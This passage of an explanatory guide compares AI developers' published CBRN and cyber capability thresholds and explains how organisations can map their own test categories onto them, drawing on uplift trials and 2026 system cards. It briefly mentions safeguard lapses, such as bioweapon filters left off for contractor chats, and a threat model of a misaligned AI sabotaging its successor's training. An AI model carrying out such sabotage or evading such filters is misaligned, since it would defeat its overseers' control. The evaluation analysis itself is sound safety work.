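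A capable model will nearly always give some help that counts under a very broad category, so the organisation will mostly get positive results. A very narrow category will mostly give negative results. Both are easy to mistake for findings about the published threshold, but only the less common results, a negative under the broad category or a positive under the narrow one, settle whether the model meets it.

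### An example: hazardous chemistry questions

Suppose a company offers students a study assistant built on an open-weight model. Under one of the company's in-house categories, "hazardous chemistry questions", the assistant must not give usable instructions for making, mixing or handling chemicals in a way that could injure someone. The company puts 400 written questions to the finished product, one at a time, and adjusts its filter if more than 2% of the answers break this rule.

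The company wants to compare this with the chemical half of OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches that threshold if, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known chemical threats. This wording comes from version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), which Anterola and colleagues used in July 2026. Anyone doing a real mapping would first have to check whether OpenAI has replaced that version.

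| Part | In-house category | Published threshold | The category is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Any chemical that could injure someone | Known chemical threats | Broader |
| Actor | Any user | Novices | Broader |
| Baseline | None; a textbook fact counts | Tools available in 2021 | Broader |
| Degree of help | Any usable instruction | "Meaningful" help that enables creation | Broader |
| Stages | Any single step | Creation; use not mentioned | Broader |
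| Size of harm | One injury | No figure | Broader, if "threats" implies more than one injury |
| Reliability | One answer counts | Not stated | Equal or broader |
| Object of the test | Finished product with its filter | What the model can do | Narrower |
| Standard of proof | More than 2% of 400 answers | Precautionary designation possible | Noted separately |
| Response | Adjust the filter | Stronger safeguards | Noted separately |

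Someone who stopped after the first few rows would call the category broader and conclude that a clean test puts the model below "High". The object of the test rules this out. The model may be able to give help that the product's filter blocks, and this help counts under the threshold but not under the category. Since the category is broader on most parts and narrower on one, the relation is overlapping. The entry might read:

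The two definitions overlap in meaning. The category covers more chemicals, users and kinds of help than OpenAI's "High" (chemical) threshold, but it counts only answers that get past the product's filter. A negative result therefore does not show that the model is below "High". The category does not cover biological threats.

If 12 of the 400 answers break the rule, all about cleaning products, the assistant fails the company's test with a 3% violation rate. The company should adjust its filter, but it has learned nothing about chemical weapons. If no answers break the rule, the company knows only that the filter and the model's refusals worked on those questions.

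The company could add a second category for the bare model, with refusals removed and follow-up questions allowed. It would also have to count answers that look harmless individually, since ordinary chemistry advice can be harmful in combination. The second category would be broader than the chemical half of the threshold, so a negative result would be good evidence that the model is below that half. But a capable model would almost certainly answer some of the questions, and the company would then need a category much closer to the threshold.

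The response row matters if the company borrows OpenAI's "High" label. The Future of Life Institute lists security controls and safeguards against misuse among the measures that OpenAI attaches to "High". If the company called its own 2% limit "High", readers could expect these measures even though the company had promised only to adjust a filter.

### Turning the parts into criteria

Some of these parts can become measurable criteria, though only through many separate judgements. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a team from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, did this for CBRN uplift. They started from developers' frameworks, in which they found three main requirements. The users must be non-experts, the help must enable them to produce and deploy a weapon reliably, and the model must give expert-level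 instruction that produces material uplift. CBRN specialists on the team and a review of research on AI safety, risk and social science supplied the details. The resulting "threshold exceedance criteria" cover the following:

- **Actor:** a person with a little relevant training. In chemistry, this means at least one college-level course but no completed major or minor in the subject.
- **Stages:** the main steps from obtaining resources to delivery, which vary with the type of weapon.
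- **Weapons and harm:** CBRN weapons, in scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties.
- **Material uplift:** a gain over what people can achieve with public tools.
- **Expert-level instruction:** teaching as good as that of an experienced educator with a doctorate in the field.
- **Scientific instruction:** detailed technical guidance on how to do something.
- **Reliability:** success across users with a given frequency.

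The team set a limit for each measurement. Uplift counted as material if the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for multiple comparisons, and was at least 10% of the scale. It had to appear both when people used the model to write a plan from scratch and when they used it to improve an existing one. The limit for expert-level instruction was met if reviewers gave that rating to at least 10% of a sample. The limit for scientific instruction was met if more than 70% of the plans written with the model involved such instruction. The team chose the 10% and 70% limits for instruction after consulting its specialists.

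In the trial, 527 participants wrote plans, which nobody carried out. Specialists scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. The model gave expert-level instruction in all four areas, with rates of 69% for chemical, 19% for biological, 68% for radiological and 26% for nuclear weapons, but it provided material uplift only in the radiological area. An organisation that treated "expert-level answers" as equivalent to "material uplift" would have wrongly reported uplift in the other three. Amazon added safeguards before wider deployment, and the team reports that the model no longer exceeded the limits when they repeated the tests.

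The reliability limits need more caution. The team based them on how often known plots had succeeded. Of 387 chemical plots, 11 caused 100 or more casualties, so the team set the limit for mass casualties at 3%, a success rate few people would call reliable. The radiological limit of 2% is based on a single plot with 50 casualties, half the number in the study's scenarios. The team also applied this criterion only to plans written with the model, so exceeding a limit doesn't show that the model was the reason.

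Gupta and colleagues also compared their criteria with frameworks from Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and with NIST's guidance on misuse. They marked each criterion as explicit, partial or absent. The frameworks differed most clearly on reliability, which is explicit only in Amazon's framework, partial in NIST's guidance, where it is mentioned for cyber risks, and absent from the CBRN thresholds of the other four companies. Scientific instruction is explicit in Amazon's text, partial in OpenAI's and NIST's, and absent from Google DeepMind's. Expert-level instruction is partial in OpenAI's and NIST's texts. OpenAI's is marked partial because it covers access to expert knowledge but not the quality of the teaching.

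The definitions agree more closely on other parts. Amazon and OpenAI name a non-expert actor. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NIST explicitly cover the steps needed to produce and use a weapon, and Amazon, Google DeepMind and NIST explicitly cover all four types of CBRN weapon.

These marks partly measure how closely each text resembles Amazon's, because the team built criteria around phrases from Amazon's framework, such as "interactive instruction" and "reliably produce and deploy". An "absent" mark can also indicate a stricter threshold. Without a reliability condition, for example, a model could reach the threshold by helping only a few users. The paper's references date Anthropic's policy to 2023 and Google DeepMind's framework to 2024, so readers need to check the comparison against the current versions.

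### When the threshold is vague

Gupta and colleagues had to decide what "material" meant, and readers of most published thresholds have to make similar decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* measured how common this is by scoring twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest standard), with supporting quotations. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

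Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta scored highest for defining thresholds in words, but at only 50%, which on the study's scale means a structured approach with important gaps. Google DeepMind scored 25% because it mostly had a single level for each risk. For numerical thresholds, eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Most used terms such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement was a partial exception because it referred to a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

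The scores are judgements about documents. The study did not assess whether thresholds were set at the right level, so a company could score well with a precise threshold that was far too high. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten. Its finding about vague wording still matters, because a vague word can reverse the relation between two definitions.

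Suppose an in-house category includes any model that helps at least 10 more novices per 100 complete a task, and the published threshold requires "meaningful" uplift. If "meaningful" means 5 per 100, the category is narrower than the threshold, so a positive result shows that the model has reached the threshold. If it means 20 per 100, the category is broader, and a positive result doesn't show whether the model has reached the threshold. The organisation can't work out which reading is correct by studying its own test.

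However, it can keep the measured figure as well as the positive or negative result. The two readings of the word give different results only for gains between 5 and 20 per 100, so a gain of 30 reaches the threshold on both readings and a gain of 3 on neither.

A numerical threshold doesn't always solve the problem. xAI's August 2025 framework set numerical limits, including a dishonesty rate below 50% on a benchmark called MASK, but the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had not tied the figures to any threat scenario. An organisation could match such a limit exactly and still not know which actor or harm it had covered.

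Developers sometimes depart from the literal meaning of their own thresholds. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that, on a literal reading of its threshold, many models already gave "significant help" with novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic considered this reading too literal for the risks the policy was meant to address, and found that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold. A customer who had mapped a category to the literal wording would have concluded that it had. Anthropic added that it would probably revise the wording.

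When a definition contains a vague word, an organisation should record how the two definitions relate under each plausible reading of that word and rely only on conclusions that hold under all of them. If the relation differs between readings, the organisation should mark the entry "undetermined" and note the vague word, so that the owner can ask the developer what it means.

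## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: how the definitions differ

Developers' thresholds for these weapons mostly address two dangers. A model might help people with little training make an existing weapon, or help a capable team make a new and worse one. Some developers set a separate threshold for each danger and others cover both with one, so an in-house "CBRN" category rarely corresponds to a single published threshold.

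The table compares six developers' definitions. The first two rows come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The others come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, September 2025), Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (version 1.1, 2025), Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025). Meta introduced a successor, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, in April 2026, so the Meta row gives an older definition. The other companies may have revised their texts too.

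| Threshold | Key words | Weapons | Actor | Known or novel | Size of harm | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | "significantly help" | Chemical, biological | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | Known | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Chemical, biological | Well-resourced team | Novel | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Best AI models of 2023 |
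| OpenAI, "High" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Chemical, biological | Novices | Known | No figure | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | "highly dangerous novel threat vector" | Chemical, biological | An expert, or the model alone | Novel; some known threats if the model works alone | No figure | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | All four | "low to medium resourced actors" | Not stated | "severe" | Not stated |
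| Meta, first outcome | "known medium-impact biological and chemical weapons" | Chemical, biological | "low and moderate skill actors" | Known | "medium-impact" | Implied by "uniquely enable" |
| Amazon | "expert-level, interactive instruction" | All four | Non-experts | Not stated | No figure | Public research and tools |
| Microsoft | "significant capability uplift" | All four | Anyone seeking such a weapon | Not stated | No figure | Not stated |

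The Meta and Microsoft rows need more explanation before anyone maps to them. Meta's row describes an outcome the company wanted to prevent. Meta rated a model "Critical" if it would "uniquely enable" a route to that outcome, and "High" if it gave significant uplift without enabling the whole route. Microsoft's row describes the danger in general terms. The company sorts models into four levels, from low to critical, so a mapping to Microsoft has to specify the level.

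Similar labels can also mislead, because Anthropic's CB-1 and Meta's CB1 have different definitions. Anthropic uses CB-1 and CB-2 for its two thresholds in its reports on individual models, and Meta used CB1 for its first chemical and biological outcome.

### Radiological and nuclear weapons

Google DeepMind, Amazon and Microsoft cover all four kinds of weapon, as Anthropic once did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) had two weapons thresholds, CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, and both applied to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's two current thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's 2025 framework puts nuclear and radiological risks in a "research category", which means the company studies them but has set no threshold for them.

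A firm that makes software for radiotherapy departments might have an in-house category for the misuse of radioactive sources. The category's relation to the Anthropic and OpenAI thresholds is "none", because the hazards don't overlap. If Anthropic reports that a model is below both of its thresholds, the firm learns nothing about whether the model could help someone misuse radioactive sources.

In the Amazon trial by Gupta and colleagues, the model provided material uplift only for radiological weapons. If Anthropic or OpenAI had obtained that result for one of its own models, it would have had no capability threshold to compare the result with.

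A developer may prohibit a use even if it has set no capability threshold for it. Anthropic deals with other harms in its Usage Policy. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice, both of which list all four kinds of weapon, so the radiotherapy firm should ask Anthropic what that framework provides for radiological risk.

Someone updating an old mapping might replace "CBRN-3" with "CB-1", since both concern people with basic technical training and use the words "significantly help". The mapping would then wrongly show the threshold as still covering radiological and nuclear weapons. The simplest way to avoid this error is to split an in-house CBRN category into four rows, one for each kind of weapon.

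Chemical and biological weapons should have separate rows even where a threshold names both. In the *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5, the automated test results for CB-1 and CB-2 are all biological, and a separate section covers chemical risk. A firm mainly concerned about chemical risk should read that section before relying on the overall finding.

### Novices, experts and new weapons

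OpenAI defines novices as people with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example of such a background. A chemistry graduate would fit Anthropic's lower threshold but not Gupta and colleagues' chemistry criterion, which excludes anyone with a completed major or minor in the subject. An organisation may measure less uplift in members of the public than in graduates, because people need some knowledge to follow technical advice. It may measure more if the graduates already know what the model tells them.

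Google DeepMind sorts actors by resources instead of skill. The two often go together, but a wealthy group with no scientists may have too many resources to fit Google DeepMind's wording and still count as novices under OpenAI's. A lone expert with little money may fit Google DeepMind's wording but not OpenAI's. If an in-house category is defined only as "unsophisticated users", it is unclear which of these people it covers, so the organisation should record skill and resources separately.

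At the upper level, Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. The team doesn't have any of the small number of world-leading specialists, which Anthropic suggests could mean hundreds of people. The model has to fill the gap between a good young scientist and one of those specialists. A test with undergraduates can't show whether it does, even if the uplift is large.

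Summarising the two levels as "novices and known weapons" and "experts and novel weapons" works for Anthropic but only partly for OpenAI. A model also reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. A regulated threat may be a known one, so an in-house category for "novel pathogens" would not cover everything that counts as "Critical".

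Thresholds that don't distinguish known from novel weapons are easier to map to in one respect, because a positive result for either kind could count. But the findings are harder to use, because if Amazon reported that a model had reached its threshold, a reader couldn't tell from the definition alone whether the model had helped with a known weapon or a novel one.

### How much harm

SB 53 covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and Gupta and colleagues used scenarios with 100 or more casualties. Anthropic's upper threshold is far higher. A footnote limits it to weapons that could have consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19", which killed millions of people. OpenAI's two biological and chemical thresholds contain no figure, but its framework as a whole addresses "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or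 economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

If a model could help a well-funded team develop a new chemical weapon able to kill 300 people, the resulting incident would be large enough for the California definition but too small for Anthropic's footnote. Because chemical agents don't spread from person to person, the footnote probably leaves few chemical cases within the upper threshold, even though the threshold's title includes them. If an organisation has an in-house category for "new toxic agents", most of its cases would be too small for Anthropic's threshold, so the organisation shouldn't record the category as narrower than that threshold just because both mention novel chemical weapons.

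Anthropic's lower threshold is harder to place because "serious potential for catastrophic damages" has no figure. Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached this threshold, so it evidently doesn't require proof of harm on the scale of its own examples of catastrophic risk. If the phrase meant harm on that scale, few known weapons might qualify. The mapping should record the size of harm as "catastrophic, no figure".

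### The baseline year

OpenAI's baseline for "High" is 2021, before the public had capable chatbots. Anthropic's upper threshold uses a baseline of what a team could do "in a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023", while its lower threshold has no stated baseline. Amazon compares a model with other publicly available research or tools, which seems to mean those available at the time of the test.

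An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Suppose 10% of people can complete a harmless laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 18% with the best AI models of 2023, and 36% with everything publicly available in late 2026. A new model raises the figure to 40%. Its uplift is 30 percentage points against the 2021 baseline, 22 against the 2023 baseline and 4 against the 2026 baseline. If an organisation had defined a "meaningful" gain as 10 points, the new model would exceed that threshold against the fixed baselines of 2021 and 2023, but fall well below it against a baseline that moves with what is publicly available.

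A fixed baseline can put a firm over the limit even if it uses an ordinary model. Once AI assistants in general are much more useful than the tools of 2021, every new assistant of similar quality also exceeds the limit, including a cheap model that adds nothing to what people can already get. The finding is correct under the definition, but it doesn't show whether the firm's own product makes anything worse. To find that out, the firm also needs to compare its product with current public tools and record the result in a separate column.

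Nobody can reproduce the internet of 2021 exactly. Testers can forbid chatbots and switch off AI summaries in search results, but the pages participants find may still contain newer material, some of it written with AI. A control group with today's internet and no AI is therefore probably a little better equipped than OpenAI's definition assumes, so the measured gain is likely to understate the gain over 2021. A faithful comparison with Anthropic's 2023 baseline would need models that their developers may have withdrawn. An organisation should describe what its control group actually had instead of writing only "compared with baseline".

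### From CBRN-4 to replacing a specialist

Anthropic has rewritten its upper threshold twice since March 2025, and the changes don't all point in the same direction.

| Version | Actor | What the model must do | Weapons and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 (CBRN-4) | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | "substantially uplift" their development capabilities | CBRN; no size of harm |
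| 3.0, February 2026 | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | Significantly help them make and deploy a weapon | Chemical and biological; damage far beyond COVID-19 |
| 3.3, May 2026, retained in 3.4 | Well-resourced team | Substitute for scarce specialists | Chemical and biological; consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

A model could reach CBRN-4 by designing novel weapons, substantially speeding up existing processes or dramatically lowering technical barriers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped state programmes as the defining actor and replaced this list with "significantly help". In April, Anthropic accepted that many models already met that wording on a literal reading.

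In May, Anthropic changed the criterion to whether a model can take a specialist's place. The team must be able to go from design to deployment, and the model must let it do what it could otherwise do only by recruiting a world-leading expert. Anthropic explained briefly that the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern".

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that a model may now give significant uplift and still not meet the threshold. The first example came within weeks, in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the June system card for that model and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The company judged that the threshold had not been crossed, but also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Read literally, the February wording would have made that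 statement close to a positive finding.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, objects that the new text looks only at replacing scarce experts, to the exclusion of other routes. The objection has force. Suppose a team already employs a leading specialist, and a model lets that person finish in one year what would have taken three. This could have counted under CBRN-4 as a substantial acceleration, but it doesn't clearly count now because the model hasn't replaced anyone. On the other side, almost any competent model helps a research team a little, if only by summarising papers, so a threshold based on help alone stops separating one model from another. The new question is a better test of whether expertise is still a barrier. An organisation that worries about speed should keep an in-house category for acceleration and mark it as partly outside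 Anthropic's threshold.

The harm clause, by contrast, became broader. February's text required damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while May's requires only comparable consequences. Because the new definition is narrower on the kind of help but broader on the size of harm, the two versions overlap under the rule for combining parts, and an organisation can't assume that a finding under one holds under the other.

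Anthropic also changed its planned response. In 2025 it expected CBRN-4 to require its ASL-4 standards for deployment and security, which it had not yet written in detail. It now plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, and to share early-warning proposals with policymakers. It includes stronger security, roughly the fourth level of a scale by the research organisation RAND, only in its recommendations for the whole industry.

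### One test result under each definition

Suppose a biotech software company tests its fine-tuned open-weight model with the refusals removed. It recruits 200 science graduates without laboratory experience and gives them a harmless task that stands in for part of making a known biological weapon. Half can use the model and the internet, and the other half can use the internet but no AI. The task takes weeks, and 45 of the 100 people with the model complete it, compared with 20 of the 100 without it. Allowing for chance, the model probably enables between 12 and 38 more people per 100 to complete the task.

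| Threshold | How to read the result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel | Evidence of help to the right kind of actor | A judgement on "significantly", the remaining stages and catastrophic potential |
| Anthropic, novel | Settles nothing | A test with a well-resourced team and a novel design problem |
| OpenAI, "High" | Points towards the threshold; the gain over 2021 is probably no smaller | Evidence that the help enables creation of the threat, beyond one part of it |
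| OpenAI, "Critical" | Settles nothing | A test with experts, or of the model working alone |
| Google DeepMind | Evidence of uplift if the graduates fit the resource limit | An estimate of the added harm |
| Meta, first outcome | Possible significant uplift; some people also succeeded without the model | Evidence that the model uniquely enables a whole route |
| Amazon | Partial evidence of material uplift | Public AI tools for the control group; expert-level teaching; reliable production and use |
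| Microsoft | Evidence of uplift | The criteria for each of the four levels |

The 25-point difference alone doesn't show whether the model meets any of these thresholds. It is most relevant to OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower thresholds, which were written for people like the participants. To apply Google DeepMind's threshold, the company would also need the other two terms of the earlier formula, the number of people who might try and the harm each success would cause. Amazon's baseline requires a third group with access to public AI tools. If that group did as well as the group using the company's model, the model would provide little or no uplift under Amazon's definition, even though the 25-point difference from the internet group would remain.

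If the task had represented work with radioactive material, the rows for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta would all be marked "not covered", though the result could still count for the other three companies. A report that said only "the model failed our CBRN test" would hide both differences. The company should publish, or at least keep, the two success rates, the participants' training, the tools each group had and the stages the task represented, so that someone can later compare them with any of the definitions.

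### What the laboratory trial shows about uplift

The invented test has a clearer outcome than the best real one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet only. The participants carried out biological tasks in a laboratory, whereas those in Gupta and colleagues' trial only wrote plans. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

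Nine successes in total are too few to show much about AI's effect, though the results suggest it made no difference or a slightly negative one. A rough calculation gives a 95% range for the difference from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet to about 6 in favour of AI, so the study can't rule out a 5-point increase in the success rate, from 6.6% to 11.6%. For an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling of the internet group's rate, it would have needed about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as it had.

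The individual tasks gave more information, since many more people completed at least one. Pooling them, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, a modest benefit. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

Small gains per task can compound over a sequence. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three successive stages, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.7. At the lower end of the range, the overall chance would fall to about 40% of its original value. At the upper end it would rise eighteenfold, which is impossible because a starting chance of 6.6% would end up above 100%. The calculation assumes the same gain at every stage, and the trial's own completion rates showed no sign of such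 a rise. Even so, an average gain of 1.4 times per task could still matter.

Whether the trial showed "significant" help depends on the standard used. It provides no support for a doubling in completed sequences, though it doesn't exclude one. Its central estimate is a 40% improvement per task, which some readers might accept as significant, but the range includes no effect. The findings therefore don't settle whether models from mid-2025 had reached a threshold such as Anthropic's lower one. They count against confident claims that those models could already take an ordinary novice through difficult laboratory work.

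The trial's control group had no AI, so the trial is of little use for assessing risk against Amazon's kind of baseline. It is a better match for OpenAI's baseline, although the internet in 2025 differed from the internet in 2021. The trial also studied novices, so it has almost no bearing on Anthropic's upper threshold.

No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. This is a serious gap because the systems now on sale are much more capable than those of mid-2025, and the earlier trial can't be used as evidence that they are safe. An organisation also can't assume that a better score on biology questions brings an equal gain in laboratory work, which requires manual skill, time and the ability to notice mistakes. A mapping should list the earlier trial in the evidence column with the date of the models tested, and mark newer models as "not measured".

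### Anthropic's split finding in 2026

Anthropic has had to decide on new models largely by judgement because there is so little direct evidence. In its system cards from June to September 2026, it reached the same two conclusions for each release, but with varying confidence.

| System card | CB-1, known weapons | CB-2, novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Treated as reached | Not crossed; "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models |
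| Opus 5, 24 July | Treated as reached | Not crossed; weaker overall than Mythos 5 in this area |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Judged to have the capability | Not crossed, "with some uncertainty" |
| Opus 5.5, 22 September | Treated as reached | Not crossed; several of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses remained |

The split is possible because the two thresholds concern different actors and tasks. A model may explain established methods well enough to help a graduate but still make mistakes that only a leading specialist would catch.

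The CB-1 finding for Opus 5 is mostly precautionary. Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether the model passes the threshold. It reasoned that Opus 5 was more capable than earlier models, such as Sonnet 4.6, that it had already "conservatively treated" as having the capability. Anthropic adds that once the necessary safeguards are in place, deciding exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less, and that it may discuss the question in less detail. This approach makes sense for a developer choosing safeguards, but it leaves open how much help the model gives, which a buyer may want to know.

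Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses firmer language, saying the company judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, returns to "treat". The difference may only be one of drafting, but a mapping should keep each card's verb, because "judged to have" and "treated as having" imply different standards of proof.

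For CB-2, Anthropic relied heavily on comparisons between its own models. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests and slightly better on some, but Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger. Since Mythos 5 was below the threshold, Anthropic placed Opus 5 below it too. It reasoned similarly about Opus 5.5, which differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic thought kept that model below the threshold. If Anthropic revised its judgement of the Mythos models, it would need to review its findings for both Opus models.

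Outsiders can check little of this. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, notes that the finding depends heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of appeared in May, in the card for Opus 4.8. Automated tests are the easiest for a customer or another laboratory to repeat, and Opus 5 had already matched Mythos 5 on them. A buyer therefore has to trust Anthropic's reading of expert trials it can't rerun.

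The findings also don't determine the safeguards in a particular product. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have the same two results, but Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.8 and gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards of its Fable models. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different restrictions. Fable is on general sale, while vetted organisations can use Mythos with more permissive safeguards in biology. If a research institute moved from Fable to Mythos, the capability finding would stay the same, but its staff could get more help with biology.

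Safeguards do not always cover every route to a model. According to Constantin, Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that its bioweapon classifiers, the filters that screen for such requests, had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic's protections for CB-1 include classifiers, so an organisation that had recorded a model as filtered because it had reached CB-1 would have been wrong about those contractors.

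The hospital group from the earlier examples, if it licensed Opus 5.5, could record the result as follows:

As a precaution, Anthropic treats the CB-1 threshold, which covers known chemical and biological weapons, as reached, though the size of the uplift is not stated. CB-2 covers novel weapons that could cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic judges that this threshold has not been crossed, partly by comparison with Mythos 5.1. Neither threshold covers radiological or nuclear weapons. This information comes from the system card of 22 September 2026, read with policy version 3.4.

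## Cyberattack: how the definitions differ

Developers' cyber thresholds mostly address two dangers: a model might help an unskilled person carry out a serious attack, or it might carry out an attack without human help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026), which is based on discussions among the Forum's member companies, describes an emerging consensus on these two dangers. The companies still differ on how well protected the target must be, whether finding a flaw is enough and how much harm must follow, and Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold.

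A few technical terms recur in the definitions. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break into a system, and an exploit is a working method for doing so. A zero-day vulnerability is one that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. A hardened system is one whose owner has taken extra steps to make it hard to attack, such as installing every update and limiting who can log in.

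### The published wording

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches one of them, "High", if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It may do this by automating operations from start to finish against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

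A model can reach "Critical" in either of two ways:

- Without human intervention, and equipped with tools, it can find zero-day vulnerabilities and develop working exploits for them in many hardened, critical real-world systems. The exploits must cover "all severity levels".
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out complete, novel strategies for attacking hardened targets.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an online forum, objects that "High" requires "automating", although models might greatly help human attackers before they automate anything. However, OpenAI's definition covers a model that removes bottlenecks "including by" automating, so the two kinds of automation it lists may be examples rather than requirements. An organisation that maps a category such as "advice to hackers" should record how that category relates to "High" under both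 readings.

The Forum's report collects the other companies' wording as it stood in January 2026. Meta has since replaced its framework, and the others may have changed theirs.

- Google DeepMind's "Cyber uplift level 1" applies to a model that gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale".
- Meta described three outcomes. Cyber 1 is the automated compromise, from start to finish, of a company-sized network that follows best security practice, for instance with all updates installed and a second proof of identity at login. Cyber 2 is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-day vulnerabilities in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and repair them. Cyber 3 is widespread economic damage to people or companies through long, large-scale frauds and scams.
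- Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled person, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of cyberattack. The model must give this person material uplift, beyond other public research and tools, in discovering new, high-value vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation.
- Microsoft has four levels. A "Low" model helps people gather public information about threats but can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack. A "Medium" model helps a low-skilled person with phishing and similar deception by partly automating tasks such as choosing targets. A "High" model gives someone of low to medium skill meaningful uplift with highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure. A "Critical" model gives a low-skilled person meaningful uplift in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or enables a well-resourced expert to carry out novel and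 effective strategies against hardened targets.

OpenAI and Microsoft define the same labels differently. A model that teaches beginners to find and exploit major vulnerabilities but automates nothing could be "Critical" under Microsoft's definition, but would be below "High" on the narrow reading of OpenAI's.

### Anthropic's policy has no cyber row

The threshold table in version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has four rows: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None covers cyberattack. The Forum's report lists a cyber threshold for Anthropic, the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", but Anthropic published a complete rewrite of the policy eleven days after the report. Anyone who copies the Forum's table will therefore map to a threshold that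 isn't in the current policy.

The row on misaligned systems covers a few cyber cases. It concerns AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. A model that broke into its developer's computers to tamper with its successor's training might count, but the same model helping a criminal rob a bank would not.

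Anthropic still tests for cyber ability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it has cited the public benchmarks Cybench and CyberGym, and in 2025 it tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with hacking exercises and simulated networks. But the policy sets no level to compare the results against. Anthropic deals with other harms in its Usage Policy, which governs what customers may do but sets no level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary.

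Anthropic's risk reports must cover the threats in the table but can include others, so a cyber finding may appear in one report and not in the next. A customer who needs a cyber commitment should ask about the Frontier Compliance Framework, because California's law and the EU Code both name cyberattack. The mapping should have "no threshold" in the Responsible Scaling Policy column, because "below threshold" would suggest that Anthropic had compared the model with a definition and found that the model did not meet it.

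### Attacker, target, task and harm

The table compares the main definitions on the four points where they differ most.

| Threshold | Who attacks | Target | What the model must do | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
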